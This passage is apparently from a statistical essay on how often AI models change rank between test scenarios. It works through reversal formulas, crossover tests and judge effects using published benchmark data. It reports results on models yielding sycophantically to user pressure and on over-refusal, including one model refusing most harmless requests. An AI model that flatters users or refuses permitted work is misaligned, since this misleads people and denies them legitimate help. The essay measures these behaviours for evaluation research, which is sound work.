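| 0.95 | 0.05 | 10% | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 14% | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 20% | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 0.33 |
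| 0.3 | 2.3 | 40% | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 44% | 0.13 |
| 0 | no model variance | 50% | 0 |

The rate climbs quickly as the correlation falls from 1. At 0.99, 4.5% of pairs reverse, and at 0.9, one pair in seven does. Among ten models, about six of the 45 pairs would be in opposite orders in two families of scenarios that correlate at 0.9, though a tester who reports that correlation may give the impression that the families rank models identically.

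At the other end, a weak correlation predicts the order of a pair only slightly better than a coin toss. Mischel's ceiling of 0.30 corresponds to a reversal rate of 40%. The correlation of 0.32 implied by Endler and Hunt's anxiety inventories gives almost the same rate, so if the assumptions hold, about two in five pairs of people would change order from one anxiety-provoking situation to another. About 40% of model pairs would also change order on a feature of agent behaviour that only just met Zhao and colleagues' threshold of 0.30.

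When the spreads differ, the shortcut from variance components to r underestimates a positive correlation. The ratio of model variance to model plus interaction variance then equals the correlation multiplied by 2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²), a factor less than 1. In the example with standard deviations of 10 and 30, this factor is 0.6. The shortcut would put r at 0.6 and predict that 30% of pairs reverse, but none do. The reversal rates given above for the voice agents use this shortcut, so they may be too high.

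### Large gaps and small gaps

A reversal rate averages over close pairs and distant ones. Someone who already knows that model A leads model B by a certain margin can do better. Let δ be A's true lead in the first family, and let both families have the standard deviation σ. The expected lead in the second family is rδ, and the actual lead varies around that value with a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − r²)). The chance that B comes out ahead is

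Φ(−rδ / (σ√(2(1 − r²))))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the spreads differ, σ is the standard deviation in the first family.

| A's lead in the first family | r = 0.9 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 23% | 32% | 42% | 47% |
| 1σ | 7% | 17% | 34% | 44% |
| 2σ | 0.2% | 3% | 21% | 39% |
| 3σ | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 11% | 33% |

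Suppose models' refusal rates have a standard deviation of 10 points in each of two scenario families, and the correlation between the families is 0.9. Two models 5 points apart in one family would swap ranks in the other about a quarter of the time, while models 20 points apart would almost never swap. More than nine in ten reversals would involve models less than 10 points apart, although such pairs make up only half of all pairs.

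When the correlation between two scenarios is low, a model's large lead in one is much less likely to hold in the other. At r = 0.2, even a lead of three standard deviations, which only about 3% of random pairs have, would reverse a third of the time.

These formulas use the true lead. An observed lead is partly luck and tends to be larger than the true lead, especially if the tester picked A because it came top.

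### An application to multilingual benchmarks

In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) report the components used in these formulas. They ran seven models with published weights on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages. Nine of the benchmarks tested understanding, mostly with multiple-choice knowledge questions, and the other six tested reasoning, with mathematics problems, reading comprehension and commonsense questions. They then fitted a statistical model to separate the effects of AI model, benchmark and language, and their interactions.

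| | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, model | 14.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Standard deviation, model by benchmark | 6.1 points | 11.9 points |
| Implied correlation r | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Expected reversal rate | 17% | 44% |

The standard deviations come from the paper, and the last two rows are calculated from the formulas above. For reasoning, r is 5.7² / (5.7² + 11.9²), or 0.19. Of the 21 pairs that seven models make, about nine would change order between two typical reasoning benchmarks, and three or four would between two understanding benchmarks.

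The two groups also differ in what a large lead is worth. On understanding, a model 32 points ahead on one benchmark would fall behind on another about 1% of the time. On reasoning, a 26-point lead would reverse 39% of the time. (Both leads are about two standard deviations.)

Uppadhyay and colleagues concluded that a single score for multilingual reasoning is misleading and that testers should report each benchmark separately. A reversal rate near 44% would support both conclusions. They attributed the interaction to mathematics, commonsense and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to) being different capabilities. The size of the interaction can't confirm that explanation. Better evidence would be the two mathematics benchmarks ranking the models alike and the commonsense benchmarks ranking them differently.

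The equal-spread assumption is also doubtful here. A weak model can score close to zero on mathematics problems that require an exact answer, but it gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. Scores are therefore likely to spread more widely in mathematics. Some of the 11.9 points may come from that difference in spread, in which case 44% is too high.

The statistical model also included two measures that vary between models. One was how many pieces a model's tokenizer, the software that prepares text for it, splits a word into. The other was how closely the model's internal representation of a language resembles its representation of English. To the extent that these measures explain why some models do better overall, they reduce the variance attributed to the model term. The seven models' plain averages on reasoning have a standard deviation of 10.4 points, nearly twice the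 model term's 5.7. Because each average covers six benchmarks, the variance of these averages still includes a sixth of the interaction variance. Subtracting that sixth gives a correlation of about 0.38 and a reversal rate of 38%.

Much of that spread comes from one model. Sarvam-30B averaged 38% on reasoning, while the other six averaged between 53% and 68%. Without Sarvam-30B, the standard deviation of the averages drops from 10.4 to 5.8 points. If the interaction stays the same, the correlation falls to about 0.07 and the reversal rate rises to 48%. The order of the remaining six models on one reasoning benchmark would then barely predict their order on another.

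Uppadhyay and colleagues also report that the languages rank similarly in difficulty across models. The median Kendall's W over the benchmarks was about 0.75, on a scale from 0 for no agreement among the rankings to 1 for identical rankings. As with the difficulty of the voice agents' calls, this is agreement about the order of the scenarios, not the order of the models. The models could still change rank between English and Hindi even if Hindi were harder for all of them.

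### Few models, related models and mixed scenarios

The formulas describe a large population of models, but most studies test only a handful, so their estimates of the variance between models are imprecise. Even if the scores are exactly normal, the 95% confidence interval for a variance estimated from seven models runs from about 0.4 to 4.8 times the estimate. For DEPART's reasoning benchmarks, that range alone is compatible with reversal rates between roughly 32% and 47%. With four models, as in the variance analysis of the voice agents, the interval runs from about 0.3 to 14 times the estimate.

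The number of reversals also varies widely from one comparison to the next. If two benchmarks ranked seven models in unrelated ways, half the pairs would reverse on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. A tester who compared only two such benchmarks could easily see a third of the pairs reverse and wrongly conclude that the rankings partly agree.

Adding similar systems improves an estimate of the variance between systems less than their number suggests. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) studied benchmarks on which a language model grades the answers, using 42 systems made from 14 models with three prompts each. Anand could estimate the smallest detectable difference between two systems to within about 7%, because that estimate drew on tens of thousands of gradings. The estimate of the variance between systems depended on the systems alone, and its uncertainty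 was larger than the estimate itself.

The predicted reversal rate can be badly wrong when models fall into clusters. Suppose five models from one developer score around 80 in each of two scenario families, and five from another score around 40. Within each group, the standard deviation is 3 points and a model's place in one family is unrelated to its place in the other. The correlation over all ten models is about 0.98, because the gap between the groups is much larger than the spread within them, and the formula predicts that 7% of pairs will reverse. But 20 of the 45 pairs are within a group, and about half of those will reverse, so the true rate is about 22%. For a buyer who has already narrowed the choice to the stronger group, the rate is about 50%.

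For this reason the correlation depends on which models a study includes. Adding a few weak or old ones raises the model variance and makes the ranking look more stable. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the model variance fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% of the total on three of the four sets of test items. Most buyers choose among close competitors, so a correlation calculated over a wide range of models overstates how stable the ranking is for them.

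The choice of scenarios matters in the same way. Beavis and colleagues note that when breeders test in a more uniform set of environments, the interaction variance falls and the variance between genotypes rises. A breeder who tests only on irrigated fields will see consistent differences between varieties, but some of that consistency would disappear if the breeder also tested on dry land. Similarly, a test with only plain harmful requests should produce steadier ranks than one that also includes disguised requests and agent tasks.

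Using a single r also means assuming that every pair of scenarios is equally correlated. If half the pairs correlate at 0.95 and half at 0.05, the average correlation is 0.5, for which the formula gives a reversal rate of 33%. The true average rate is 29%, so the error is small. The larger problem is that no pair has a rate near 29%, because half reverse 10% of the time and half 48%. Testers who have the scores for each scenario family should calculate the correlations separately or count the reversals.

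### The generalizability coefficient

So far each ranking has come from a single scenario or a single benchmark. Most published rankings come from averages, and the same variance components show how far such a ranking would survive a new draw of scenarios. If a tester averages over k scenarios, with n runs of each, the generalizability coefficient is

G = model variance / (model variance + interaction variance/k + error variance/(kn))

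It is the share of the total variance in the models' averages that reflects lasting differences between models. Plant breeders calculate the variance of a genotype's average over several environments in the same way. The method comes from educational testing, where the rows are usually people. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, traces it to a 1972 book by Cronbach and colleagues.

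With one scenario and no error, G is the ratio used above for r. For k scenarios without error it becomes

G = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

G is the expected correlation between models' averages over k scenarios and their averages over k new scenarios of the same kind. If the averages are roughly normal, arccos(G)/π is the share of pairs of models that would change order between the two sets.

For the six reasoning benchmarks in DEPART, r = 0.19 gives a G of 0.58, so two different sets of six such benchmarks would still put about 30% of model pairs in opposite orders. For the nine understanding benchmarks, G is 0.98 and the reversal rate is 6%.

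Error can also reverse ranks when there are few runs. On IT support calls, the model accounted for 1.1% of the variance in the voice agents' conciseness, and two agents would swap ranks between single calls almost half the time. Averaging over 80 calls with five trials each reduces the interaction's contribution from 16.1% to 0.2% and the residual's from 74.9% to about 0.2%, so G is 0.74. The anxiety inventory was reliable for the same reason. A user who makes one call and a company that handles thousands can therefore correctly draw different conclusions from the same data.

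The coefficient G counts a source of variation as error only if the tester has allowed it to vary. Anand also varies the judge, the language model that grades the answers. If judges favour different systems, the formula needs another term, the variance of the system-by-judge interaction divided by the number of judges. Adding test items doesn't reduce this term, so with a single judge, G on the benchmark MT-Bench could not exceed 0.60 when Anand drew judges from a pool of nine, or 0.80 when the pool contained only the six current judges.

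The model variance is in the numerator of G, so G is uncertain when that variance is estimated from few models. In an analysis of five models, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.251 with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the ranking could be anywhere from worthless to good.

G applies only to comparisons between models that faced the same scenarios. Its formula leaves out the scenario main effect because that effect shifts every model's score equally. A claim about a model's level, such as "it refuses at least 95% of harmful requests", also depends on how hard the scenarios are. For such claims Gui uses an index of dependability, which also counts the scenario variance as error. In Gui's study, 24 automated systems graded essays by 300 candidates, and the two figures were nearly equal, at 0.773 for relative standing and 0.763 for level, because the tasks and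 grading systems shifted all the candidates' marks together by very little. In AI tests, the scenarios often shift all the models' scores a great deal. In task completion on airline calls, the scenario accounted for 27.3% of the variance and the model for 3.3%, so changing the calls could alter every agent's pass rate without changing their order.

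## Telling a real reversal from noise and measurement error

Two models that are equally good in every scenario will still often seem to trade places. Chance decides which one scores higher in each scenario, so, ignoring ties, they rank in opposite orders in any two scenarios half the time. With five scenario families, the probability that the same model leads in all five is 1/16, so a tester will see at least one reversal 94% of the time. Using more prompts doesn't make these reversals less frequent, because it shrinks the score gaps but chance still decides which model leads.

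Chance can also hide a small but consistent lead. Suppose model A gives the desired response 73% of the time in each of two families and model B 70% of the time. With 100 prompts per family, B will score higher than A in a given family 32% of the time, and the models' order will differ between the two families 43% of the time. With 1,000 prompts per family, the order will still differ 13% of the time.

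### Correcting the correlation for unreliable scores

Noise lowers the cross-scenario correlation in the same way. An observed score is a true score plus an error. If the errors in two families are independent, they don't change the expected covariance between the families, but they do add to the variance within each one. Therefore

observed r = true r × √(R₁R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores, meaning the share of the observed variance in each family that comes from true differences between models. Charles Spearman published the correction in 1904, which is the same equation rearranged:

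true r = observed r / √(R₁R₂)

If the true correlation is 0.9 and both reliabilities are 0.7, the observed correlation will be about 0.63. A tester who applies the reversal-rate formula from the previous section would then expect 28% of model pairs to change order, when the true rate is 14%.

A tester can estimate reliability by giving every model two batches of different prompts from the same family and correlating the two sets of scores. If that correlation is 0.54, the average of both batches has a reliability of 2 × 0.54/(1 + 0.54), or 0.70. With pass/fail scores, one batch of n independent prompts is enough for a rough estimate, because a model with a pass rate of p has an error variance of about p(1 − p)/n.

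The correction is unreliable when there are few models. It can even produce impossible values: an observed correlation of 0.80 with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 gives a corrected correlation of 1.23. The correction also assumes independent errors. If one judge grades both families and prefers model A's style, A's scores are inflated in both, and the observed correlation may be too high instead of too low. Even a perfect correction gives only an average over all pairs, so to find out whether A and B change places, a tester has to look at the gap between them in each family.

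### Testing one pair of models

For each family, let z be the gap between two models divided by the gap's standard error. A common rule is to claim a reversal between two families only if the gaps have opposite signs and both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, meaning both values of z exceed 1.96 in size. *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters* (Miller, Molinari and Stoye, 2024) shows that this is stricter than necessary, and that 1.64 is enough for a 5% error rate.

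A false reversal is most likely when A has an enormous true lead in one family and exactly ties with B in the other. A is then certain to come out ahead in the first family, so the tester reports a false reversal only if the second gap comes out significantly in B's favour. With a threshold of 1.64, that happens 5% of the time. A significant gap in A's favour would not be a reversal, so the threshold only needs to guard against errors in one direction. It stays at 1.64 even if the errors in the two gaps are correlated, unless the correlation is below about −0.75.

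The test is very cautious when two models tie in both families. Such models seem to reverse half the time, but they pass the test only 0.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.05), because one gap has to exceed 1.64 standard errors in A's favour and the other has to do so in B's.

The test also misses most small reversals. Suppose A truly leads by 5 points in one family and trails by 5 in the other, with scores around 70%. With 140 prompts per family, the test will detect the reversal about 5% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,400 prompts per family. Miller and colleagues constructed a test that is less conservative near zero, but they advise against using it because it can indicate a reversal when both gaps are a tiny fraction of their standard errors. They also prove that, among tests without this defect, the more conservative test is the most powerful for most degrees of correlation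 between the errors, so a tester who wants to detect smaller reversals will have to collect more data.

Failing to find a significant reversal is poor evidence that A leads in both families. Nor does a significant gap on agent tasks and a non-significant one on harmful requests show that the models differ only on agent tasks. Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions*, explain that no test can establish that the models differ in only one family without further assumptions, because no amount of data can show that a gap is exactly zero. They suggest testing instead whether the larger gap is more than some chosen multiple of the smaller. This test can show that A's lead depends heavily on the family, but not that B is ever ahead.

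### Searching a whole table

Gail and Simon published the best-known test for crossovers in 1985, to find out whether one treatment in a clinical trial was better for some patients and another was better for others. With two groups of patients, or two scenario families, their test is the 1.64 rule. Hudson and Shojaie give its p-value as half the probability that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds the smaller of the two squared z-values.

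With more families, the test measures how far the observed gaps are from the nearest pattern without a reversal. That pattern sets either all of A's leads or all of B's leads to zero, whichever takes the smaller change. So the tester adds up z² over the families where A leads, does the same for those where B leads, and compares the smaller sum with a critical value, which is 6.50 for five families at the 5% level. Suppose A leads in two families with z = 1.9 in each, and B leads in three with z = 1.5 in each. The sums are 7.22 and 6.75, so the test finds a crossover, although none of B's leads would pass 1.64 alone. The test doesn't show which families B is truly ahead in.

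This test too has limited power. A review, *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials*, describes it as biased and not very powerful. In simulations with 100 subgroups, *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) found that newer tests detected crossovers better because they set aside the subgroups pointing clearly the other way. On data that Gail and Simon analysed, *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reports a p-value of 0.0877 from their test and 0.0403 from a newer one. Because the choice of test can affect the result, a tester should make it before seeing the scores.

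In 1984, Adelchi Azzalini and David Cox proposed a test that examines every two-by-two subtable, meaning every combination of two rows and two columns. *Selecting genotypes by clustering, for qualitative genotype by environment interaction* (Moro and Denis, 1997) applied it to single subtables from plant trials. Like the test above, Azzalini and Cox's test requires both gaps to pass a threshold in opposite directions. But they set the threshold to give a 5% error rate when both true gaps are zero, which for large samples is a z of only about 1.0. If A has a large true lead in one family and ties with B in the other, this threshold produces a false reversal 16% of the time. A z threshold of 1.64 is safer for claims about a particular pair of AI models.

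The threshold must also rise with the size of the table. A table of ten models and five families has 450 subtables. If all ten models were equally good, a threshold of 1.0 would produce about 22 false reversals. Reducing the expected number to 0.05 requires a threshold of about 2.4.

Plant breeders have used these tests for decades, and many apparent crossovers fail them. Moro and Denis analysed the yields of 41 cultivars at seven locations. They sorted most of the cultivars into six groups, each led by one cultivar that did at least roughly as well as the rest of its group at every location. There were still 52 crossovers between leaders and other members of their groups, but none was significant. Moro and Denis warned that this didn't show with confidence that the leaders were superior at every location.

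The number of significant crossovers also depends on assumptions about the noise. Singh, Ceccarelli and Grando (1999), in *Genotype x environment interaction of crossover type*, fitted a linear regression to the yields of each of 64 barley lines over 21 combinations of place and year. When they allowed the error variance to differ between barley lines, 38% of pairs crossed significantly, compared with 19% when they assumed it was the same for all of them. Pass/fail scores for AI models have unequal error variances, since a rate near 50% is much noisier than one near 95%.

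Yang (2007), in *Crossover Genotype-Environment Interactions under Mixed Models*, found in barley trials that treating random effects as fixed also made crossovers more likely to appear, and warned that significant ones may therefore receive too much emphasis. A fixed-effects model uses each estimated gap unadjusted. A random-effects model treats the interactions as draws from a distribution and shrinks each towards zero according to how noisy it is. Suppose A leads B by 4 points on average over many families but trails by 2 in one of them, a deviation of −6. If half the variance in such deviations is noise, the best estimate of this deviation is −3, which puts A ahead by 1 in that family.

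Shrinkage is most useful when someone scans a large table for reversals, because the most striking ones are likely to be partly due to luck. If a buyer chose one pair of models and two families in advance, and has plenty of data on each, shrinkage will make little difference.

### A worked example: sycophancy in two formats

A small table in *Safety Under Scaffolding* shows how much these decisions matter. Five models answered 70 questions that put social pressure on them to agree with the user, once in multiple-choice form and once in open-ended form. Each score is the percentage of answers that resisted the pressure.

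| Non-sycophantic answers (%) | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 | 29.3 |

Two of the ten pairs reverse. GPT-5.2 leads Opus 4.6 by 15 points in multiple choice and trails it by 15 in open-ended form, and DeepSeek and Mistral also trade places. Each score comes from 140 responses. The standard error of a gap between rates p and q is √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n), which gives the following values of z, first with n = 140 and then with n = 70:

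| | Gap (points) | z, 140 responses | z, 70 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 minus Opus 4.6, multiple choice | +15 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 minus Opus 4.6, open-ended | −15 | −2.7 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek minus Mistral, multiple choice | +10 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek minus Mistral, open-ended | −5 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

The reversal between DeepSeek and Mistral fails every version of the test. With 140 responses, the reversal between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 passes even the strict rule, because both values exceed 1.96.

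But the 140 responses cover only 70 different questions. Each model answered every question once directly and once through a program that asked it the whole question three times and then had it combine the answers. If a model answers the same way both times, the second response adds no information. With n = 70, the 95% confidence intervals for the two gaps are −1.4 to 31.4 points and −30.3 to 0.3. Both include zero, so the reversal fails the strict rule, though it still passes the 1.64 rule with a p-value of 0.036.

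That p-value would be fair if the tester had chosen GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 before seeing the results. If the tester chose the pair because it reversed, the test has to allow for the ten pairs in the table. The simplest adjustment multiplies the p-value by ten, which gives 0.36 with 70 questions and 0.056 with 140 responses, both above 0.05.

The effective sample size is between 70 and 140. If c is the correlation between a model's two answers to the same question, the effective sample size is 140/(1 + c), and the reversal fails the strict rule once c exceeds about 0.68. But these calculations ignore that both models answered the same questions. If the models tend to resist pressure on the same ones, the gap between them is less noisy than calculated. A correlation of only 0.16 between the two models' results would raise both values of z above 1.96 even with n = 70. The percentages alone therefore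 can't show whether the reversal is more than noise, but a paired test on the answers to each question might.

New questions would be better still. In the main part of the same study, which had about 500 multiple-choice questions, Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by 49.0% to 42.5%. If Opus 4.6 usually leads in multiple choice, it is ahead in both formats and there is no reversal.

The reversal could also come from scoring, because a program read off the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones. If the judge was equally lenient towards all five models, every open-ended score would rise and the order wouldn't change. But if it favoured Opus 4.6 over GPT-5.2 by more than 15 points, it could have created the reversal by itself. Bias that large seems unlikely, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* can't rule it out, because the 200 scores it compared with a second judge's were for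 responses from a different part of the study. So the table shows, at most, a reversal between two combinations of format and scoring method.

The correction for unreliability changes less here. The correlation between the two columns is 0.71, which implies that 25% of pairs reverse. Treating the 70 questions as independent gives reliabilities of about 0.90 and 0.88, a corrected correlation of 0.80 and a reversal rate of 20%. This correction may be too large, because a model that was lucky with the 70 questions in one format was probably also lucky with them in the other. With only five models, the 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.98.

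### Reversals that come from the judge or the test setup

All the tests above deal with sampling error, which falls as the number of prompts rises. Judges and test setups can also reorder models, and more prompts won't remove that effect. A tester needs to know how often judges and setups cause reversals before attributing one to the scenarios.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. One of the six, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then judged every response under 12 sets of instructions that were worded differently but defined harm the same way. Some asked for a verdict on each claim in the response and others for a single overall verdict, and some gave the judge the role of a safety expert. The responses stayed the same, so any change in the ranking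 came from the judging.

The wording of the instructions changed the scores a lot. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, yet it was the highest of the six models' rates under all 12 sets of instructions. Stricter wording raised most models' rates together, so the rankings changed much less than the rates. The mean Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.89 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.96), so on average at most about 5.5% of model pairs switched order between two sets of instructions.

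Those reversals were mostly in the middle of the ranking. Sonnet 4.6 was safer than GLM-5 under nine sets of instructions, less safe under two, and tied under one. Zhang also resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and counted how often a pair changed order between at least two of the 12 sets. Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 did so in 83.6% of the resamples, and Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 in 67.9%. These percentages are high partly because a pair counts even if only one of the 12 rankings disagrees with the others. Zhang describes MiniMax M2's position as the safest model as stable, but it changed order with GPT-4.1 in 51.5% of the resamples. In the actual data, MiniMax was at least as safe as GPT-4.1 under all 12 sets, so its lead was consistent but small.

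When Zhang divided the 12 sets of instructions among three judge models, the mean tau fell to 0.74, which means that at most 13% of pairs, on average, were in opposite orders. Each judge had different instructions, so this comparison mixes the effects of judge and wording. It still gives a rough idea of how much two studies might disagree if each chose its own judge and wrote its own instructions.

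For very similar models, the setup can matter far more. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on five benchmarks. It varied the prompt template, the randomness of the output, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method, which made 48 setups for four of the benchmarks and 12 for the fifth. For each pair of models, it calculated the share of setups that reversed the order found in most setups.

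| Benchmark | What it tests | Setups against the majority, least stable pair | Orders of the three models that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 48% | 5 of 6 |
| BBQ | social bias | 44% | 4 of 6 |
| ToxiGen | implicit hate speech | 35% | 5 of 6 |
| XSTest | refusal of harmless requests | 29% | 6 of 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | social bias | 25% | 3 of 6 |

These shares understate how often two testers would disagree. If 3 of 12 setups favour A and the other 9 favour B, two different setups chosen at random will give opposite orders 41% of the time. For the least stable pair on TruthfulQA, the figure is about 51%, as would be expected for two equally good models. On XSTest, a tester could have produced any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing a suitable setup, though one of the six appeared only with the most random output setting.

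Part of the instability on TruthfulQA came from mixing two scoring methods. One looked for an answer in the model's written text, and the other compared the probabilities the model assigned to the available answers. All 12 setups with probability scoring ranked the three models identically. For the least stable pair of models, 36% of the setups with written answers went against the majority, compared with 48% for both methods together. The sycophancy table has a similar weakness because its two columns also use different scoring methods.

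Li and colleagues tested only three models of similar size, and they don't claim that their 48 setups are typical of what testers use. Their figures for the least stable pairs shouldn't be applied to models that are far apart. Li and colleagues do show that when close competitors change rank between two scenario families with different setups, the reversal may be due to the setups alone.

A tester can treat disagreement between setups as another source of unreliability. If two setups put 13% of pairs in opposite orders when scoring the same responses, their rankings have a correlation of about 0.92, under the assumptions of the reversal-rate formula. Suppose two scenario families have a true correlation of 0.9, but a different judge grades each family, so each family's scores have a reliability of 0.92. The observed correlation will be about 0.83, and 19% of pairs will seem to reverse instead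 of 14%, even with unlimited prompts.

If possible, the tester should run every scenario family under the same set of judges and setups. The reversal rate between setups within one family then serves as a baseline, and the rate between families has to exceed it before the tester can attribute reversals to the scenarios. The sycophancy study didn't include such a comparison, so the closest available baseline is the 13% that Zhang found with several judges on a different benchmark. At that rate, a table of ten pairs would have one or two reversals, and the sycophancy table has two.

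## Reversals in tests of safety and compliance

*Safety Under Scaffolding*, the study behind the sycophancy table in the previous section, tested six well-known models on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests). Based on its scores, two models swapped order between two benchmarks in a third of comparisons. Every reversal that was clearly larger than noise involved over-refusal. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on all four benchmarks, so its lead never reversed, at least when it answered directly.

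### Six models on four benchmarks

The study covered Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 Maverick, in the versions available in February 2026. Each model received up to 2,617 questions and requests in each of four setups, one direct and three through the kind of software developers use to build agents. After exclusions, 60,112 scored responses remained.

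BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy benchmark are multiple-choice. BBQ has 800 questions about short passages describing people from different social groups. When a passage doesn't contain the answer, the unbiased choice is "unknown". TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The sycophancy benchmark has 500 questions that put social pressure on the model to share the user's opinion. The over-refusal benchmark mixes 375 harmless requests that can look dangerous with 125 harmful ones, and a model scores by answering the harmless requests and refusing the harmful ones.

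| Score in direct use (%) | BBQ | TruthfulQA | Sycophancy | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 49.0 | 88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 92.7 | – | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 90.7 | 42.5 | 55 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0 | 69.0 | 11.0 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.3 | 79.7 | 34.6 | 66 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 88.7 | 83.7 | 32.2 | 78 |

The BBQ and TruthfulQA scores come from a follow-up run on 300 questions from each benchmark. The over-refusal scores were calculated by subtraction from each model's overall and multiple-choice rates, so they are accurate to about one point (three for Gemini). Gemini has no sycophancy score because an older version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was used for those questions by mistake.

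Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.2 rank first, second and third on both BBQ and TruthfulQA. On BBQ, the bottom three are Llama 4, DeepSeek and Mistral, in that order, and on TruthfulQA the order is reversed. The ranking changes much more on over-refusal, where GPT-5.2 falls to last place and Llama 4, which is last on both TruthfulQA and sycophancy, comes second.

### Counting the reversals

The next table shows how many pairs of models switch order between the two benchmarks in each pair. The last column includes only those that meet the 1.64 rule from the previous section, which requires the two gaps to be in opposite directions and each to exceed 1.64 standard errors. The counts in that column are minimums, because a few cases are too close to settle from rounded scores.

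| Benchmarks compared | Pairs reversed | Pass the 1.64 rule (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ and TruthfulQA | 3 of 15 | 0 |
| BBQ and sycophancy | 2 of 10 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA and sycophancy | 1 of 10 | 0 |
| BBQ and over-refusal | 6 of 15 | 1 |
| TruthfulQA and over-refusal | 7 of 15 | 5 |
| Sycophancy and over-refusal | 6 of 10 | 4 |

Of the 75 comparisons, 25 reverse. The three multiple-choice benchmarks account for only six of these, and none of the six passes the test. Based on these scores, the benchmarks for bias, truthfulness and sycophancy may rank the models identically.

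The overall reversal rate of 33% averages very different rates. None of the 27 comparisons involving Opus reverses. Among the other five models, 25 of 48 do, which is about what unrelated rankings would produce, but the rate depends on which benchmarks are compared. Between two multiple-choice benchmarks, 27% of the comparisons among these five reverse, while between a multiple-choice benchmark and over-refusal, 73% do. Among these five, then, the less sycophantic or more truthful of two models does worse on over-refusal more often than not.

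GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 show the clearest reversal. GPT-5.2 leads by 31.5 points on sycophancy and 21.7 on TruthfulQA, but trails by about 27 on over-refusal. Each gap is more than six standard errors, so the reversal would remain statistically significant after correcting for all 75 comparisons. At least two other reversals would too. GPT-5.2 and Mistral change order between sycophancy and over-refusal, and so do DeepSeek and Llama 4.

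GPT-5.2 did badly on over-refusal, refusing 57.1% of the harmless requests. Llama 4 refused about 22% of them and still refused 94.4% of the harmful ones. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, judged the responses. A second judge agreed with it on 94.7% of a sample, so judging error probably doesn't explain a 27-point gap.

Three-quarters of the requests in this benchmark are harmless, so a model that answered everything would score 75% and one that refused everything would score 25%. This matters to anyone who reads the score as a measure of safety. A tester worried mainly about harmful requests would give more weight to the 125 harmful ones, which could change the models' ranking even if their behaviour stayed the same.

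### The bottom three

The complete reversal among Llama 4, DeepSeek and Mistral depends on small differences on BBQ. Llama 4 trails Mistral by 14.7 points on TruthfulQA, which is more than four standard errors. It leads Mistral by 3.3 points on BBQ, which is only 1.4 standard errors, and the other two gaps among the bottom three on BBQ are smaller still. If the lead over Mistral held over all 800 BBQ questions, it would be about 2.2 standard errors, enough to meet the 1.64 rule.

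In the follow-up run, the models answered the BBQ questions in three more versions of the test, where they also reviewed their answers for bias under increasingly strict instructions. Mistral came last or tied for last in every version, so its position is more credible than its narrow deficit alone suggests, although all four versions used the same 300 questions. In a separate experiment with 60 multiple-choice BBQ questions, DeepSeek scored highest of five models at 96.7%, GPT-5.2 scored lowest at 90.0%, and Mistral scored slightly higher than Llama 4.

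Llama 4's rank also depends on how the scoring program extracts its answers. Llama 4 often reasons at length and mentions several options before choosing one. When the program began taking the last valid option in each response as the answer, Llama 4's score on BBQ rose from 76.7% to 93.0%, while the other models' scores hardly changed. At 76.7%, it would have ranked last on BBQ as well as on TruthfulQA, and two of the three reversals between those benchmarks would have disappeared.

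Opus's clean sweep also calls for caution because developers built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. The same code ran every model, and the paper reports that its main finding held when Opus was excluded. But that check can't show whether Opus benefited from prompts it had helped write, and the paper calls for a replication with software built using a different model.

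### The same models in four setups

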